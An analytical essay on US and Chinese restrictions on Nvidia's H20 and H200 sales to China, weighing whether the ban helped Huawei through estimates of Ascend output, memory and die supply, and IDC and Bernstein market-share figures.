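By 2026 Nvidia's licensed business in China had shifted to the H200, though Kress said in February that the chip had not yet produced any revenue there. In the quarter to late July, H200 shipments to customers based in China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue of $89 billion, or under $890 million, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October.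 This was about 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter. The $2.4 billion could include some H20s, which are also Hopper chips.

In November Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter and assumed no data-centre chip sales from China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates in first report since Huang's exit* (2026). Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. This statement is better evidence about actual sales than the forecast, because Nvidia had also assumed no Chinese data-centre computing revenue in its August forecast for the quarter that brought in the $2.4 billion.

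She did not say why. Beijing was still withholding import approvals, but Hindustan Times' *Nvidia 'no longer' shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) linked the halt to tighter US export curbs. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that Nvidia's China sales were also under closer scrutiny after revelations about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The forecast of no sales may therefore reflect decisions in Washington or at Nvidia as well as Beijing's restrictions.

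## Did withholding the H20 help Huawei?

Chinese companies bought very few new H20s after April 2025, first because Washington restricted sales and then because Beijing discouraged purchases. Supporters of selling the chip argue that its absence gave Huawei the customers it needed. Supporters of restriction reply that Huawei was already selling every Ascend it could make, so keeping the H20 out left China with less computing power.

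### The case for selling

Huang's argument that the bans strengthened Chinese chipmakers was partly about money. He valued the opportunity in China at $50 billion (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*), and any of that money that goes to Huawei helps pay for its next chip.

The effect on software could last longer. Chinese developers mostly write for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, which is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. A company that moves to Ascend chips has to adapt and debug its code, and some of that work makes CANN easier for the next company to use. Once enough companies have moved, Nvidia might not win them back even if Washington lifted every control, and Huawei could sell the same chips and software abroad.

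The Trump administration adopted a version of this argument in July 2025. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the policy a "sliding scale", in which the US lets Nvidia sell better chips to China as Huawei's chips improve, so that Nvidia's are always more attractive. If the limit on Nvidia's chips were fixed, Huawei would have the market to itself once its own chips passed that limit.

Rhodium Group doubts that this would work. A better Ascend chip would prompt Washington to release a better Nvidia chip, which would give Beijing another reason to support Huawei. Chinese companies also have to plan for the possibility of another American ban, so they would keep investing in domestic chips while buying from Nvidia.

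### The case for restriction

The Institute for Progress had urged BIS to restrict the H20. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Nvidia's sales would only fill a gap until China's own production caught up. They argued that Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency before the US controls began and would pursue it whether or not Nvidia could sell there.

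In the meantime, H20s would help companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba improve their models. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the computing goes into generating the answers, which is inference, and the H20 is well suited to that. More chips would also let these companies serve more users. Patel and colleagues accepted the decision to license the H20 but opposed going further until China could ship a competitive chip in large volumes.

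The two sides mainly disagree about whether Huawei was short of buyers or short of chips. Suppose Huawei can make 800,000 Ascends and Chinese companies would buy 1.5 million AI chips of any kind. If Nvidia sells 400,000 H20s, Huawei still sells all 800,000 Ascends and China has 1.2 million chips. If companies would buy only 900,000 chips in total, those 400,000 H20s could cut Huawei's sales to 500,000.

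Unlike in the example, the H20 and the Ascend were not interchangeable, so a company could be desperate for computing power and still not want an Ascend.

### Who wanted the 910C

Huawei had interested customers well before the April 2025 licence requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei already has a new chip to rival Nvidia's AI GPUs* cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that early talks could lead to orders for more than 70,000 Ascend 910C chips, worth about $2 billion, or nearly $29,000 each. Baidu, ByteDance and the state-owned carrier China Mobile had tested the 910C.

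Huawei began taking orders late that year. In April 2025 it planned to start mass shipments as early as May and had already delivered some chips, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, which gave no total for the planned shipments. The licence requirement came that same month, so Huawei must have prepared this expansion while Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely.

State-backed buyers had the strongest reasons to choose Huawei. Local governments were building computing centres in 2025, many with implicit instructions to buy Chinese chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Private internet companies were harder to persuade. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei had struggled for years to win large orders from China's technology companies. Those years include the one after the H20 ban, so losing the H20 evidently did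 not make these companies switch to Huawei in large numbers.

Some of them turned to other domestic suppliers. ByteDance bought about 20,000 accelerators from Cambricon, a smaller Beijing chip designer, in 2024. Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold in 2025 and four new large buyers entered its top five, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales. Epoch AI calculates that the average price of Cambricon's main chip rose 26% and thinks the H20 ban probably increased demand, although the price may also have risen because ByteDance had received a discount the year before.

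Technical problems also deterred buyers. There were rumours of defects in the 910B. Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware. They take this as a sign that export controls were working, but it also weakens the claim that any company short of chips would have bought every Ascend on offer.

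### How many chips Huawei could make

Most analysts put Huawei's 2025 output at 700,000 to 805,000 Ascend chips. Mizuho Securities' estimate, reported in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), includes the older 910A. Epoch AI collected several other estimates, including one from the brokerage Bernstein, and settled on about 800,000.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | Processor dies in them |
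|---|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | – | – | 200,000 | – |
| Mizuho | – | – | 700,000 | – |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1,458,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1,400,000 |

The officials' figure is far below the others. Epoch AI suggests the officials may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would explain much of the gap.

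The last column counts one die for each 910B and two for each 910C. Patel and colleagues' total is 15% higher than Bernstein's in finished chips but 39% higher in dies. Reading reports of "millions" of Ascend dies as counts of 910Cs would therefore overstate the number of 910Cs.

Many of the dies came from Taiwan, where TSMC made more than 2.9 million that reached Huawei in violation of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. That would be enough for at most about 1.45 million 910Cs. By the same analysts' figures, the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained about 2 million dies in total, so the TSMC dies could have covered both years if few were lost in assembly.

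SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, also produced dies. Its yields were poor, and Mizuho estimated that only about 30% of 910Cs were usable. SMIC also gave most of its advanced capacity to phone processors, which were more profitable. Patel and colleagues still expected it to have enough capacity for Ascends by the end of 2025.

They thought high-bandwidth memory was the real limit on Ascend production. With enough of it, they estimated, Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000. China had accumulated about 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month after the US announced memory controls in December 2024 and before it enforced them. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

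That stockpile seems to have outlasted 2025. In a later study of Huawei's production, Epoch AI estimates that leftover Samsung memory and stacks smuggled in during 2025 could support about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. Huawei may have been saving memory for 2026, or it may have lacked the capacity to package more chips. Weak demand would also have left memory unused, so the leftover stock is some reason to doubt that memory strictly limited production.

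Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告*, a report on China's AI chip market, instead identifies chip manufacturing and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, as the main bottlenecks in 2025. Bernstein expects supply to hold the market back until about 2027, when demand could become the limit. The analysts disagree about which part was scarce but agree that supply was short. Their output estimates don't show how many orders Huawei had waiting.

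The number of H20s that Nvidia couldn't sell also supports the supply argument. Nvidia estimated that it lost $10.5 billion in H20 revenue up to late July 2025. At Epoch AI's average price of about $11,400, that is about 920,000 chips, more than Huawei's entire output for the year. Even if Nvidia's figure was too high by a third, Huawei would have had to take most of its chips away from other customers to replace the missing H20s.

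### IDC's shipment figures

The research firm IDC estimates that Chinese buyers received about 4 million AI accelerators in 2025. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of them (55%) and Huawei 812,000 (20%). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

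These figures make it possible to work out each company's second half of 2025:

Nvidia, first half of 2025: 678,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.21 million

Nvidia, second half: 2.2 million − 1.21 million ≈ 0.99 million

Huawei, second half: 812,000 − 300,000 ≈ 510,000

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 0.99 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | just over 300,000 | about 510,000 | 572,000 |

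IDC's shipment totals for Nvidia are hard to reconcile with its H20 sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the ban, and analysts cited by Epoch AI put 2024 shipments at about 1 million. That leaves roughly 500,000 for early 2025, less than half of IDC's figure for the first six months. Nvidia sold only a few thousand H20s in China in the second half of the year, but IDC's figure for that period is almost a million accelerators.

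IDC did not say which products it counted, or whether they included Nvidia's banned B200 and B300, as the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) noted in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026). Smuggling can explain only part of the difference. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that computing power equal to 312,000 H100s was smuggled in 2025. That would be 125,000 chips if all of them were B200s, which are about 2.5 times as powerful as H100s.

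The less powerful RTX Pro 6000D is another candidate. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's China-exclusive RTX 6000D reportedly gets lukewarm reception in China* that banks expected Nvidia to make 1.5 million to 2 million of these cards in 2025. But Reuters reported in *Nvidia Debuts RTX6000D to Weak China Demand* (2025) that some large technology companies declined to order the card. The CAC discouraged others from buying it. The card was also too new to account for the first half of the year.

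Other cards that met the export rules probably make up much of the rest. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes buying such cards as one of China's two routes to Nvidia computing power; the other is renting chips abroad. IDC may also have counted some H20s late, if it records a chip only when the finished server ships.

If these estimates are roughly right, Nvidia's shipments of products other than the H20 rose from about 0.7 million in the first half of 2025 to nearly 1 million in the second. Some buyers who could no longer get the H20 may therefore have switched to another Nvidia product.

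Huawei was also one of several companies that gained. The growth rates in Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) imply a total market of about 1.9 million accelerators in the first half of 2025 and 2 million in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's half-year shipments fell by about 530,000, while other companies' combined shipments rose by about 640,000. Huawei accounted for at most 270,000 of that increase, or roughly two-fifths.

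IDC counts units, so a modest workstation card and a two-die 910C each count once. Its figures are a poor measure of how much computing power either company supplied.

### Bernstein's market shares

Bernstein gives Huawei a much larger share. It estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the market in 2025 and forecast 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). TMTPost's earlier article, *Nvidia Share of China AI-Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), reports Bernstein's estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share as 54%, almost the same as IDC's. Neither article explains why the estimate changed or says whether Bernstein measured units or revenue.

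The 40% figures could plausibly be shares of revenue. Nvidia's 2.2 million cards would have brought in as much money as Huawei's 812,000 if the average Nvidia card cost 37% as much as the average Ascend. That could be true if most of the cards Nvidia shipped were cheaper models. Bernstein may also have left out some products that IDC included.

Huang cites Nvidia's lost market share as evidence that the controls failed. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, and in May 2026 he said the company had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to Forkast. But Nvidia's share would have fallen even if Huawei had gained no customers from the ban, because Nvidia was selling less.

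The same problem affects forecasts of what would happen if sales resumed. In July 2025 TrendForce's *NVIDIA H20 & RTX PRO Drive China's AI Chip Market* predicted that lifting the H20 ban would raise foreign chips' share to as much as 49%. Nvidia could reach that share by taking customers from Huawei or by selling to companies that Huawei could not supply.

### The ban, Beijing's pressure and Huawei's own progress

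The April ban came too late to greatly affect how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025, because Huawei already had many of the Taiwanese dies and much of the foreign memory it used that year. The ban could still affect who bought the chips and what they paid, and a higher price would help Huawei even if it sold no more of them.

About 510,000 of Huawei's 812,000 shipments came in the second half of the year, after Washington had promised H20 licences and while Beijing was discouraging purchases. Huawei had planned to expand 910C shipments from May anyway, so Beijing's pressure does not account for the whole increase.

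Beijing's pressure kept many H20s out of China. At $11,400 each, the autumn sales that Kress had thought possible would have been about 175,000 to 440,000 chips, but Nvidia sold only a few thousand. If H20s take customers from Huawei, as supporters of selling them argue, Beijing's guidance protected Huawei in the autumn much as the American ban had in the spring.

This pressure began before the ban. Rhodium Group notes that China's state planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules in 2024 that technically ruled out new H20 installations, although officials may not have enforced them. Some state-backed customers would probably have moved to Huawei whatever the US government did.

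### The Ascend 950 in 2026

Private internet companies finally showed strong interest in a later chip, the Ascend 950. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model, which it had optimised for Huawei's chips. Within days ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were contacting Huawei about new orders, according to Reuters. The price of the 950PR, the first version of the chip, reportedly rose by about 20% (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

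The rush is weak evidence of demand for the 910C a year earlier, because by the time of the rush buyers had a newer chip and a leading model that already ran on it. It does support Huang's point about software, since DeepSeek had given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to V4 for optimisation. But the H20 ban was only one possible reason for that choice. DeepSeek also faced the older US controls on stronger chips and Beijing's push for domestic ones.

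Huawei was short of chips this time. It planned to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Reuters reported that output would fall short of demand. Patel and colleagues had predicted that, without more foreign memory, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips of all kinds that year. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million.

Their forecast for Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory was close. They expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI estimates that it will support about 240,000 Ascends of a newer type. Huawei made up much of the difference by giving the 950PR a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories could supply in quantity. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half the 910C's and well below the H20's 4.0. Reuters's statement that the 950PR significantly outperforms the H20 is true of arithmetic but not of memory bandwidth.
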